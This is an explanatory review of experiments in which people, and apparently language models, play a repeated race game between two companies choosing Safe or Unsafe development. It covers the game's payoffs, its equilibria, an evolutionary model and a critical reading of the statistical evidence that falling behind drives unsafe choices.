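# How AI agents and people choose between safe and unsafe options in repeated games

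## The question and the race game

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice several times and can see what everyone did in earlier rounds before choosing again. Experimental economists use such games to study how people cooperate, retaliate and take risks. Repetition allows behaviour that a single choice cannot show, such as punishing a rival, forgiving it or trying to catch up. In recent years, researchers have had language models play these games too. Some of the games offer an option that is faster or better paid but unsafe. Researchers can use these to compare people and models directly, by giving both the same rules and counting how often each takes the unsafe option.

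The central case is a stylised race between two companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran it online in 2024 and 2025 with paid participants matched in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Unsafe development is faster and earns more immediately, but it raises the chance that a winner loses everything at the end. In 2026, researchers had language models play the same race. The first measure for both people and models is the unsafe rate, the share of choices that were Unsafe.

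A developer who fears being overtaken may skip safety work it would otherwise do. Researchers have used formal models to make this argument for about a decade, but Fernández Domingos and Han point out that there was little direct evidence of how people act in such a race. Earlier experiments on contests had shown that people often gamble more when a gamble improves their standing, but few looked at a repeated race in which the risky action both speeds the player up and adds to an accumulating danger. The two researchers therefore kept the competition identical for every pair and varied only the size of the danger. They wanted to know whether unsafe choices depend on that danger, the player's taste for risk, or the state of the race.

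The case for testing models with such games is a little different. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) argued that models will interact frequently and repeatedly with people and with one another, and that their inner workings are hard to read. Economists' methods for studying people rely only on observed choices, so they are useful for models too. The paper's results on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating, show what repetition adds. When OpenAI's GPT-4 played against a program that betrayed it once and always cooperated after that, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Human data are useful for comparison, because a model's unsafe rate of 30% is hard to call high or low without a figure for people under the same rules.

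### The rules

Two players choose at the same time in every round. A Safe choice moves a player 1 step forward, and an Unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a small sum in an experimental currency, and the amount depends on both choices. For the participants, 100 units were worth £2.

| Own choice | Payoff if the opponent chooses Safe | Payoff if the opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
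| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from sharing 4 units each round in proportion to the companies' speed, then deducting 1 unit from any company that chose Safe. Two companies of equal speed get 2 units each, so each keeps 2 if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, it made 1.5 of the round's 2.5 steps and gets 1.5/2.5 × 4 = 2.4 units. Its Safe opponent gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after the deduction. Whatever the opponent chooses, Unsafe earns a company 1.4 units more than Safe in that round.

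A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, a virtual die ends the race with a probability of 20%. The chance that a race lasts exactly *w* rounds is 0.2 × 0.8^(*w* − 5), for *w* of five or more, and the mean length is nine rounds. The instructions gave the mean as ten, an arithmetic error that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only when they analysed the data. One race in five ends after five rounds, and about one in nine lasts fifteen or more. The ending is random so that players can't know which round is the last and choose Unsafe in it without fear of a response from the other player.

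When the race ends, the player with more steps receives a prize of 100 units. If the two are tied, each gets 50. A lead of half a step wins the same prize as a lead of five. The prize is much larger than the payoffs from the rounds. If both players choose Unsafe in all nine rounds of an average race, each earns 18 units from those rounds.

The danger comes last. A player who has won or tied may suffer a setback, a random event that wipes out all of that player's earnings from the race, prize included. Its probability is

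setback chance = risk cap × (own Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played).

The risk cap is the chance that a winner who always chose Unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything. Fernández Domingos and Han set it at 10%, 60% or 90%, kept it fixed for the whole race and told both players what it was. A winner who never chose Unsafe faces no risk, and neither does a player who finishes behind, however often that player chose Unsafe. The loser keeps the round payoffs but does not get the prize if the winner suffers a setback. One player's Unsafe choices never raise the other's chance of a setback, and the game has no bystanders who could be harmed.

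Participants' screens showed both players' last choices, their accumulated payoffs and risk, and how many steps each had advanced. Players could therefore work out the progress gap, which is their own steps so far minus their opponent's. The wording was far from neutral, since the buttons were labelled SAFE and UNSAFE and the instructions described the goal as "technological supremacy".

### A six-round race

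For example, a race with a risk cap of 90% might last six rounds. Company A chooses Unsafe in round one and Safe in the other five. Company B chooses Safe in every round.

In round one, A earns 2.4 units and B earns 0.6, and A moves half a step ahead. Both companies then move one step and earn 1 unit per round, so A finishes on 6.5 steps and B on 6. A earns 7.4 units over the six rounds, and the prize brings its total to 107.4. Because one of A's six choices was Unsafe, its chance of a setback is 90% × 1/6 = 15%, and its expected payoff is 0.85 × 107.4, or about 91.3 units. B gets 5.6 units. If both companies had always chosen Safe, they would have tied with no risk of a setback, and each would have received 6 + 50 = 56 units.

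A single Unsafe choice thus raises A's expected payoff by about 35 units and lowers B's by about 50, even at the highest of the three caps. At a cap of 60% A's expected payoff would be 96.7, and at 10% it would be 105.6. The choice adds little risk by the end of the game because each later Safe round reduces it. A's risk is the full 90% after round one, when its only choice so far is Unsafe, then 45% after round two, 30% after round three, and 15% by the end. A company that takes an early lead and then chooses Safe sheds most of the risk and keeps the lead, if its opponent lets it.

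B can prevent this by playing Unsafe once, in round two, while A plays Safe. If both then play Safe from round three on, they finish level on 6.5 steps. Each has 7 units from the rounds and 50 from the divided prize, and each faces its own 15% chance of a setback, so each has an expected payoff of about 48.5. That is much better for B than 5.6, but both companies do worse than the 56 each would have received if both had played Safe throughout.

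Timing matters, but the unsafe rate does not measure it. If A had waited until round six to choose Unsafe, every sum in the original example would have been the same and A's rate would still be one in six, but B would have had no round left to respond. Distinguishing such races requires the trajectory, a player's full sequence of choices and positions in one race.

### How a language model plays

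A language model receives text and produces text. In the usual set-up, it has no record of the previous round except what the next request contains, so a separate program, the game engine, keeps track of the game.

Later work has adopted a procedure described by Akata and colleagues. They first turned the payoffs of a game into written rules. In each round, they combined the rules, the history so far and a question into a prompt, the text that a model receives, and sent each of the two models its own version. Neither model saw the other's answer before giving its own. The researchers then added both choices and both scores to the history and sent the next prompt, for ten rounds in all. Because nothing inside a model changes between rounds, it can learn about its opponent during play only from this history.

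Small decisions in the set-up can matter. Akata and colleagues called the two options F and J, so that loaded words would not influence the choice, and minimised the models' random variation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the same three-part prompt across 38 games and about 827,000 decisions, with payoffs in sentences instead of a table and option labels in random order. Its prompts also give the total number of rounds, which would defeat the purpose of the die in the race. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tells the model in one prompt that all players, including itself, want to maximise their points, which gives it a goal as well as a description of the game. The participants in the race played for a cash bonus instead.

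In the race, a language-model agent receives the rules and the current state as text and answers Safe or Unsafe. The game engine moves the companies forward, adds up the payoffs, draws the random ending and applies any setback. The state contains more information than in most two-option games, because a player needs to know the progress gap, its own count of Unsafe choices and the opponent's last move to choose well. When the same model plays every company, the race is self-play. If the options keep the names Safe and Unsafe, as they did for the human players, a low unsafe rate may be partly due to the word "Unsafe" itself. This is true of people too, though the word may not affect people and models equally.

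### Counting unsafe choices

The unsafe rate can be computed in several ways. The simplest is to pool all decisions and divide the number of Unsafe ones by the total. Another is to average the players' individual rates, so that every player counts equally. A third uses only round one, and a fourth uses rounds one to five, which every completed race contains.

Two hypothetical races show how far these can diverge. The first lasts five rounds, and both players choose Unsafe every time. The second lasts fifteen rounds, and both players choose Safe in the first round, Unsafe in rounds two to four, and Safe from then on.

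| Way of counting | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Mean of players' own rates | (100 + 100 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 | 60% |
| Round one only | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Rounds one to five | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The unsafe rate for the same four players therefore ranges from 40% to 80%, depending on the calculation. The first two figures differ because the long race supplies 30 of the 40 decisions and its players mostly chose Safe. Part of this difference is luck. The die rolls don't depend on how anyone plays, so over many races the early rounds of long races should not be systematically safer or less safe than those of short ones. But more data will not remove the effect of a trend within races. If players become more or less cautious as a race goes on, the pooled figure will reflect the late rounds more heavily than the mean of players' own rates does.

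Counting only rounds one to five avoids the problem, because each player then contributes exactly five choices and the first two methods give the same answer. But it leaves out the later rounds, when the race may end at any moment. Round one is useful separately because it is the only round in which players choose before seeing anything of the opponent, so their choices cannot be retaliation or attempts to catch up.

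Fernández Domingos and Han calculate the rate of Unsafe choices in more than one way. They compare the three risk caps using each participant's own rate over all rounds. The average rates in their summary of the sample start at round two, because their main analysis predicts each choice from the round before it, and no round comes before round one. In the example above, leaving out round one would raise the mean of players' own rates only from 60% to 61%, but it would lower the rate to zero for players who choose Unsafe only in round one.

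## What game theory predicts for the race

An unsafe rate is easier to interpret if we know what the players could gain from each choice. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the race game, the equilibrium depends on the risk cap and on whether players can respond to each other's moves. Most of the game's rules come from earlier models of AI races, which reached somewhat different conclusions.

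### Two earlier models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the race to build the first powerful AI as a single decision. Each of several teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity runs from 0, for teams that do not mind who wins, to 1, for teams that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

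A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. At equilibrium, these two effects balance. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a *µ* of 1.5 therefore choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five such teams, the chance is 70%.

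More information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its safety further. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is about 52%. In that case the leading team's safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, so two teams that know they are equal take no precautions. The companies in the race game have equal capabilities and can see each other's progress, which would put them close to the worst case in this model. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival for cutting safety or reward it for restraint.

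In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) had players make the choice repeatedly. Their model, published in a journal in 2020, is the source of most of the race game's rules, including the division of 4 units by speed, the 1-unit cost of Safe and the 1.5 steps for Unsafe. The main difference is that a race in their model ends when the first player completes a set number of steps and wins the prize. The model also includes a chance that unsafe work is discovered, in which case the player loses that round's earnings.

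If the finish line is close and the prize is large, payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize. Two Unsafe players reach the finish line in two-thirds of the time that two Safe players need, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round before accounting for setbacks. If a player who always chooses Unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback, two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* must be below one-third.

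Individual incentives favour Unsafe far beyond that point. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe. A Safe player ties with a Safe opponent and loses to an Unsafe one, so it gets a quarter of the prize on average. An Unsafe player gets three-quarters of it, 1.5 times as fast, and does better until *p* reaches 78%. Han and colleagues called the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, because players there end up Unsafe although they would all earn more by being Safe. In a race among five teams, the upper limit rises to 94% because at least one competitor is more likely to be Unsafe and take the prize.

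The opposite can happen when the finish line is very far away. The prize then hardly matters, and two Safe players earn 1 unit per round while two Unsafe players earn 2 × (1 − *p*). Mutual Safe is better only if *p* is above 50%. But if nobody is monitoring unsafe work, players who copy their opponent's last choice can keep Always Unsafe from spreading once *p* is above 25%. Han and colleagues concluded that policy should encourage risk-taking in this situation. That conclusion depends on their measure of social welfare, which is the players' average payoff. They also analysed setbacks that harm the other competitors, but they did not count effects on people outside the race.

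### One round and the whole race

The race game's risk caps of 10%, 60% and 90% fall below, inside and above the dilemma zone that Han and colleagues found for a near finish line. But the race game has different boundaries, and its payoffs have to be worked out separately.

In a single round, Unsafe always earns more than Safe, just as betrayal earns more than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But unlike mutual betrayal, mutual Unsafe is good for both players, who earn 2 units each instead of the 1 they would get from mutual Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore classify the round as a Deadlock game. Without the setback, players would have no reason to choose Safe.

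The setback can turn the race as a whole into a dilemma. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 50 + 9 = 59 units each. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, and each expects (1 − cap) × (50 + 18) units, which is 61.2 at a cap of 10%, 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Mutual Safe is better only when the cap exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. At the lowest cap, the race is not a dilemma, because both players do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe.

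This threshold is much lower than the 33% in the model with a finish line. In the race game, two Unsafe companies do not reach the prize any sooner, because a die decides when the race ends. Their extra speed cancels out, so their only gain is 9 units from the rounds. With a larger prize, the threshold would fall further, towards zero.

### Always Safe against Always Unsafe

The best outcome for the pair is not necessarily an equilibrium. Suppose first that players can only use Always Safe or Always Unsafe. A player who switches to Always Unsafe against an Always Safe opponent is certain to win and expects (1 − cap) × 121.6 units, which is 109.4 at a cap of 10%, 48.6 at 60% and 12.2 at 90%. If both play Always Safe, each player gets 59 units, so this is an equilibrium once the cap reaches 51.5%. Below that, each player is better off switching.

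Mutual Unsafe is harder to get rid of. A player who switches to Always Safe against an Always Unsafe opponent loses the race and earns 0.6 units per round, or 5.4 in total. Staying Unsafe is better as long as (1 − cap) × 68 exceeds 5.4, which holds up to a cap of 92.1%. At the 90% cap, staying Unsafe earns 6.8 units, slightly more than switching.

At both the 60% and 90% caps, the players therefore face a coordination problem, in which each should match the strategy it expects from the other. Choosing Safe requires more confidence that the other player will be Safe at 60% than at 90%. If the opponent is equally likely to use either strategy, Always Safe earns 32.2 units at both caps, while Always Unsafe earns 37.9 at 60% and only 9.5 at 90%.

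### Adding players who respond

People can also react to what their opponent does. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that, from the second round on, copy the opponent's previous choice. Conditional Safe opens with Safe, and Conditional Unsafe, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe, opens with Unsafe. Both are versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that researchers often find people using in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Han and colleagues had included only Conditional Safe.

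The table gives the expected payoff of the strategy on the left against each opponent, averaged over the random length of the race. The first number is for a cap of 60% and the second for 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated the payoffs for pairings with a conditional strategy by simulating 10,000 races per pairing.

| Own strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditional Safe | Against Conditional Unsafe |
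|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 59 / 59 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
| Conditional Safe | 59 / 59 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 59 / 59 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Conditional Unsafe | 101.8 / 97.4 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

Always Safe is now not an equilibrium at any cap. Conditional Unsafe plays Unsafe once against an Always Safe player and Safe from then on, like company A in the six-round race, and wins the full prize at little risk. Even at the 90% cap, it earns 97.4 units, while another Always Safe player would earn 59.

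At caps of 10% and 60%, the equilibria consist of Always Unsafe and Conditional Unsafe, in any combination. The two strategies behave identically against each other and themselves, because Conditional Unsafe opens with Unsafe and then copies its opponent, so neither player ever plays Safe. The equilibrium at 60% holds by only a small margin. Against a Conditional Unsafe opponent, Conditional Unsafe yields 27.2 units and Conditional Safe yields 26.6. At a cap above about 61%, switching to Conditional Safe would be better.

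At 90%, the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is for both to play Conditional Safe. One reason is that Conditional Safe responds to an opponent who opens with Unsafe. When a Conditional Safe player faces a Conditional Unsafe player, the two take turns choosing Unsafe, and the Conditional Unsafe player earns 46.6 units, less than the 59 they would have earned by playing Safe throughout.

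The other reason is that a losing player keeps everything it earns in the rounds, because only a winner or tied winner can suffer a setback. Against an Always Unsafe opponent, Conditional Safe chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in every round after that, so it falls half a step behind at the start and stays there. It earns 0.6 units from the first round and 2 from each of the others, for an average total of 16.6. If it matched the opponent from the first round, it would tie for half the prize and have a 90% chance of losing everything, for an expected 6.8 units. Conditional Safe even does better than the winning opponent, whose expected payoff is 11.8 units.

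This incentive comes from the rule that a losing player cannot suffer a setback. Without that rule, staying half a step behind while choosing Unsafe would offer no protection.

### A population that learns by imitation

An equilibrium analysis does not explain how players arrive at a strategy, or which equilibrium they reach when there are several. Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model to study this. Players in the model copy whatever seems to be working for others instead of calculating an equilibrium, and the model tracks how common each strategy becomes.

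The population has 100 members, each with one of the four strategies. A strategy's success is its average payoff against the rest of the population, so it depends on which other strategies are common. From time to time, a player with strategy B compares it with strategy A, which another player is using. If the payoffs are *f*(A) and *f*(B), the player switches to A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × (*f*(A) − *f*(B)))).

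The strength of selection is *β*. If it is 0, payoffs make no difference and the player switches half the time. As *β* rises, players become more likely to copy a better strategy and less likely to copy a worse one. Occasionally, with a probability called the mutation rate *µ* (unrelated to the *µ* for capability in the earlier model), a player ignores payoffs and tries a strategy at random. Mutation keeps bringing back strategies that have died out. The share of time the population spends in each possible mixture of strategies over a long period gives the predicted unsafe rate.

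In the reference version, *β* is 2 and *µ* is 0.02. This *β* makes selection very strong for payoffs of this size, so a player who sees a strategy earning 5 units more will copy it more than 99.9% of the time. At the 10% cap, Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy. At 60%, the most common is Conditional Unsafe, which earns as much as Always Unsafe against Unsafe opponents and far more against the occasional Safe one. At 90%, it is Conditional Safe.

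With these settings, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the study that had language models play the race, reports predicted unsafe rates of 99.2% at the 10% cap, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. The most common strategy changes between 10% and 60%, but the unsafe rate hardly changes, because a population of Conditional Unsafe players chooses Unsafe almost all the time. The large fall begins just above 60%, so a slightly higher middle cap would have produced a very different prediction. At the 60% cap, in a population divided equally between the two conditional strategies, Conditional Unsafe earns about 44.4 units and Conditional Safe about 42.8. Because selection is strong, this small difference is enough to produce the 98% unsafe rate.

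The human participants' behavior differed much less across the three caps than the reference version predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore raised the mutation rate to 0.05 and found that a selection strength of 0.01, 200 times weaker than in the reference version, best matched the data. With selection this weak, a player who sees a strategy earning 50 units more adopts it only 62% of the time. All four strategies remain fairly common, and the predictions for the three caps move closer together. The fitted model reproduces the main pattern in the human data, a higher unsafe rate at 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%.

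This is limited support for the theory. Without selection, the model predicts an unsafe rate of 50% at every cap, because the four strategies are equally common on average and each has a counterpart with Safe and Unsafe swapped. A model with weak selection will therefore fit almost any set of rates near 50%, whatever the players' reasons. The payoffs determine whether each predicted rate is above or below 50% and which caps have higher rates, but three caps provide only a limited test of those predictions.

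Fernández Domingos and Han first collected data at the 60% and 90% caps. They found that many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent, which their original model had not predicted. After updating the model, the researchers added the 10% cap because the new model predicted clearer differences at lower risk. They therefore predicted the higher unsafe rate at 10% before collecting that data. The updated model also matches the choices at 60% and 90%, but they had seen those choices before updating it.

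### From populations to individual players

The evolutionary model describes how common each strategy becomes after many rounds of imitation. Participants in the experiment couldn't imitate in this way, because each played only one race and couldn't see how other pairs were doing. The prediction of 98.0% Unsafe at the 60% cap therefore doesn't mean that a particular participant will choose Unsafe with a probability of 98%.

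The same problem arises with language models. Pham and colleagues use the evolutionary results as a qualitative benchmark, and point out that a language model playing against itself under a given prompt is not a sample from an evolving population. If its unsafe rate stays the same at every cap, this shows that the language model is not responding to the payoffs as successful players in such a population would, but it does not refute the evolutionary model.

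The strategies are also simpler than those a player could use, because none of them depends on the progress gap. A Conditional Safe player who is three steps behind responds to the opponent's last choice in the same way as one who is level. Fernández Domingos and Han wanted to represent players who become more willing to choose Unsafe as they fall behind, and they treat the two conditional strategies as a rough approximation of this. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether a player chose Unsafe to retaliate or to catch up.

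Leaving out other strategies also affects the equilibria. Suppose a player faces a Conditional Safe opponent at the 90% cap and plays Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in round five, and Safe from then on. The race has a 20% chance of ending after round five, in which case the player wins outright, faces an 18% chance of a setback, and expects 87.2 units. Otherwise, the opponent responds with Unsafe in round six and draws level, and the player expects 54.8 units. The player's overall expected payoff is 61.3 units, slightly more than the 59 from mutual Safe. Conditional Safe is therefore an equilibrium only if strategies like this one are unavailable, but the participants could use them.

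The theory is more useful for interpreting individual trajectories. A player following either conditional strategy should match the opponent's previous choice in every round after the first, so its strategy can be identified once the opponent switches between safe and unsafe. If the opponent never switches, the strategy may be impossible to identify. Two Conditional Safe players produce the same race as two Always Safe players, with an unsafe rate of 0%, and two Conditional Unsafe players produce the same race as two Always Unsafe players, with a rate of 100%. Self-play is especially likely to hide these differences, because both companies tend to make the same first choice and then have no change to respond to.

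## How people played the race

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people chose Unsafe in more than half of their decisions at every risk cap. Raising the cap from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and neither did participants' taste for risk. The researchers concluded that people were responding to the state of the race, above all to falling behind. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, partly because choosing Unsafe itself puts a player ahead.

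### Two tasks for real money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The session took about 20 minutes. Participants who finished it received £2 plus a bonus that depended on two tasks. Units in the game were converted at £2 per 100, so the prize for winning the race was worth as much as the fixed fee. The extra 1.4 units for choosing Unsafe in a round were worth just under 3p.

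The first task measured attitudes to risk with a method from the economists Eckel and Grossman. Each participant chose one of six gambles, and a virtual coin flip decided which of the gamble's two payoffs they received.

| Gamble | Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 | 70 | 36 |

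A person who strongly dislikes risk takes the certain 28 units. Gambles 2 to 5 offer more on average but with a wider spread. Gamble 6 has the same average as Gamble 5 but is riskier. Overall, people chose Gamble 3 most often. They learned the result of the coin flip only at the end of the session, so it could not affect how they played the race.

The race was the second task. Participants had to pass a short test on the rules before the software paired them at random. The 173 races lasted 9.56 rounds on average, close to the nine expected under the rules. The main analyses cover 338 people in 172 pairs.

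### Little response to the risk cap

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses in May 2024, before collecting any data. Their main hypothesis was that people would choose Safe more often at a cap of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's choice of gamble to predict how often they chose Unsafe, especially at 90%. The data supported neither hypothesis.

| Risk cap | Players | Mean unsafe rate, from round two on |
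|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |
| All | 338 | 58.4% |

At the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Yet people at that cap chose Unsafe about as often as people at the 60% cap. The difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The effect sizes that Fernández Domingos and Han report imply that individual rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With groups of this size, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to roughly 6 points in either direction. They do rule out anything close to the fall from 98% to 2% that the evolutionary model predicts under strong selection.

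The researchers added the 10% cap later, so their original plan did not include comparisons with it. People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at the 10% cap than at the 60% and 90% caps, a difference of less than one Unsafe choice in an average race. A caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this difference, but the averages above and the signs of the paper's test statistics both show more Unsafe play at 10%.

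It is uncertain how much of this difference the cap caused. Fernández Domingos and Han compared the participants' rates over all rounds and, after correcting for three comparisons, obtained p-values of 0.027 for 10% against 60% and 0.016 for 10% against 90%. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cap had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When they left out round one and a few participants with missing background data, both p-values rose to 0.049.

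These tests treat participants as independent, but partners respond to each other. A pair therefore provides less information than two unrelated people would, and the true p-values are probably higher. The researchers also ran regressions that allow for this dependence and account for sex, age, nationality and choice of gamble. In these regressions, the unsafe rate is still lower at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but neither difference is statistically significant.

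They suggest that the history of the race explains later choices better than the cap does. That may be true, but the cap's effect is already insignificant in the regression that leaves out earlier rounds, so adding that history can't be what makes it insignificant. The 10% group was also recruited later and had a different mix of nationalities, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Taste for risk

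People who took riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often in the race. In the preregistered analysis, the estimated effect of a riskier gamble was slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.15), with no sign that it depended on the cap. The estimate was also small and negative in all six of the researchers' later regressions.

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, studied 341 participants and found a correlation of −0.015 between the riskiness of the gamble a person chose and how often they played Unsafe. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Their estimate implies that a person who chose the riskiest gamble would play Unsafe only about 2 percentage points less often than one who chose the certain payment. The average unsafe rate was between 49% and 62% for each of the six gamble choices.

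Attitudes to risk may still influence how people play the race, because a single choice among six gambles measures those attitudes only coarsely. The race also has no guaranteed payoff like the 28 units offered in the gambles. Choosing Safe protects a player from a setback but increases the chance of losing the 100-unit prize to a faster opponent, so a cautious person could reasonably choose either option.

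Pham and colleagues found some evidence that risk attitudes affect how people play, though not how often they choose Unsafe. When they sorted players into groups with similar sequences of choices, the gambles people had taken differed between the groups (p = 0.001). The test was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han note that measured risk preferences are also usually weak predictors of strategy in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

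### Responding to the opponent

After these null results, the researchers looked for patterns in how choices depended on earlier rounds. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe, so a 75% chance of Unsafe means odds of 3. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e*^*b*, so positive coefficients make Unsafe more likely and negative ones make it less likely.

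The regressions cover 2,888 decisions from round two on. They include the risk cap, both players' last choices, the progress gap and the participants' background as factors. Half of them also include the player's first-round choice.

The opponent's last choice has the largest effect on what a player chooses. In a regression that assumes each factor works the same way in every situation, its coefficient is 0.863, which means that an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplies the odds of the player choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after the opponent chose Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe. This fits strategies that copy the opponent, such as the two conditional strategies in the evolutionary model.

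First-round choices are a weaker predictor of later choices. In the regression with the most factors, players who opened with Unsafe had about 24% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in a later round, but the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10. The result is significant only in the regression that leaves out both players' last choices and the progress gap. Fernández Domingos and Han describe it as early behavioural momentum, but it may just mean that some people like Unsafe more than others do throughout the game.

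The preregistered analysis gives weaker evidence that people copy their opponents. It uses a mixed model, a regression that allows each pair to have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. For players who had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice is 0.282 (p = 0.057), compared with 0.607 in the exploratory regressions. Much of the apparent copying therefore disappears once the model accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others.

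But the software had matched people at random, so partners had little reason to be alike before they met. Much of their resemblance probably came from responding to each other during the race. If so, the mixed model attributes part of the effect of copying to the pair and underestimates that effect.

The two analyses also give different results for the effect of the player's own last choice. In the exploratory regressions, it makes no significant difference. In the mixed model, having just chosen Unsafe nearly halves the odds of choosing it again if the opponent chose Safe and the players are about level.

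Pham and colleagues reran the most detailed exploratory regression on the public data, and their coefficients differed from the originals by at most 0.002. This confirms the calculation but isn't a replication, because the data came from the same participants. They also tried to predict people's choices with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The opponent's last choice accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions, the round number for 20%, the progress gap for 14%, the risk cap for 12% and the player's own last choice for 6%.

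The forest predicted choices poorly. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on Safe and on Unsafe choices, was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The opponent's last choice was the best of several weak predictors, and most of the variation from round to round remains unexplained. The round number was the second-best predictor in the forest, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not include it in their regressions, which therefore cannot separate a trend over the race from the effects of the other factors.

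### Does falling behind lead to Unsafe choices?

Fernández Domingos and Han named their paper after its main claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development. If they are right, the coefficient for the progress gap should be negative, because players who are further ahead should be less likely to choose Unsafe.

In the most detailed regression, the effect of the gap depends on what both players did in the previous round. If both chose Safe, it is −0.296 (p = 0.048). Adding the regression's interaction terms gives an effect of 0.170 if only the player chose Unsafe, −0.078 if only the opponent did, and 0.205 if both did.

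| Own last choice | Opponent's last choice | Calculation | Effect of one more step ahead | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.218 | −0.078 | 0.93 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.296 + 0.466 | 0.170 | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 + 0.218 − 0.183 | 0.205 | 1.23 |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, the estimate supports the claim that players choose Unsafe more often when they are behind. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind. But if a player's own last choice was Unsafe, they are more likely to choose it again the further ahead they are. The paper gives no standard errors for the summed coefficients used for this second result, so the positive effects of being ahead may not differ reliably from zero. However, the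 effect of being ahead does change significantly after a player's own Unsafe choice (p = 0.011).

The negative estimate also depends on the choice of regression. When the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the estimate shrinks to −0.238 (p = 0.113). In the preregistered mixed model, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). The regressions that estimate a single effect of the gap for all situations give small positive figures, 0.106 and 0.065, neither significant at the 5% level. On average, there is no sign that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

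A p-value of 0.048 would be modest support even for a preregistered hypothesis, and this one comes from one of several exploratory regressions. The result also applies to the case where both players chose Safe, which can have happened in only a minority of rounds because 58% of choices overall were unsafe.

There is better evidence that people react when an opponent pulls ahead. Suppose two players are level and would each choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both chose Safe. If one instead chooses Safe while the other chooses Unsafe, the player who chose Safe falls half a step behind. According to the most detailed regression, that player's chance of choosing Unsafe next rises from 50% to about 66%. The opponent's Unsafe choice alone would raise it to 65%, and being half a step behind adds only about one point.

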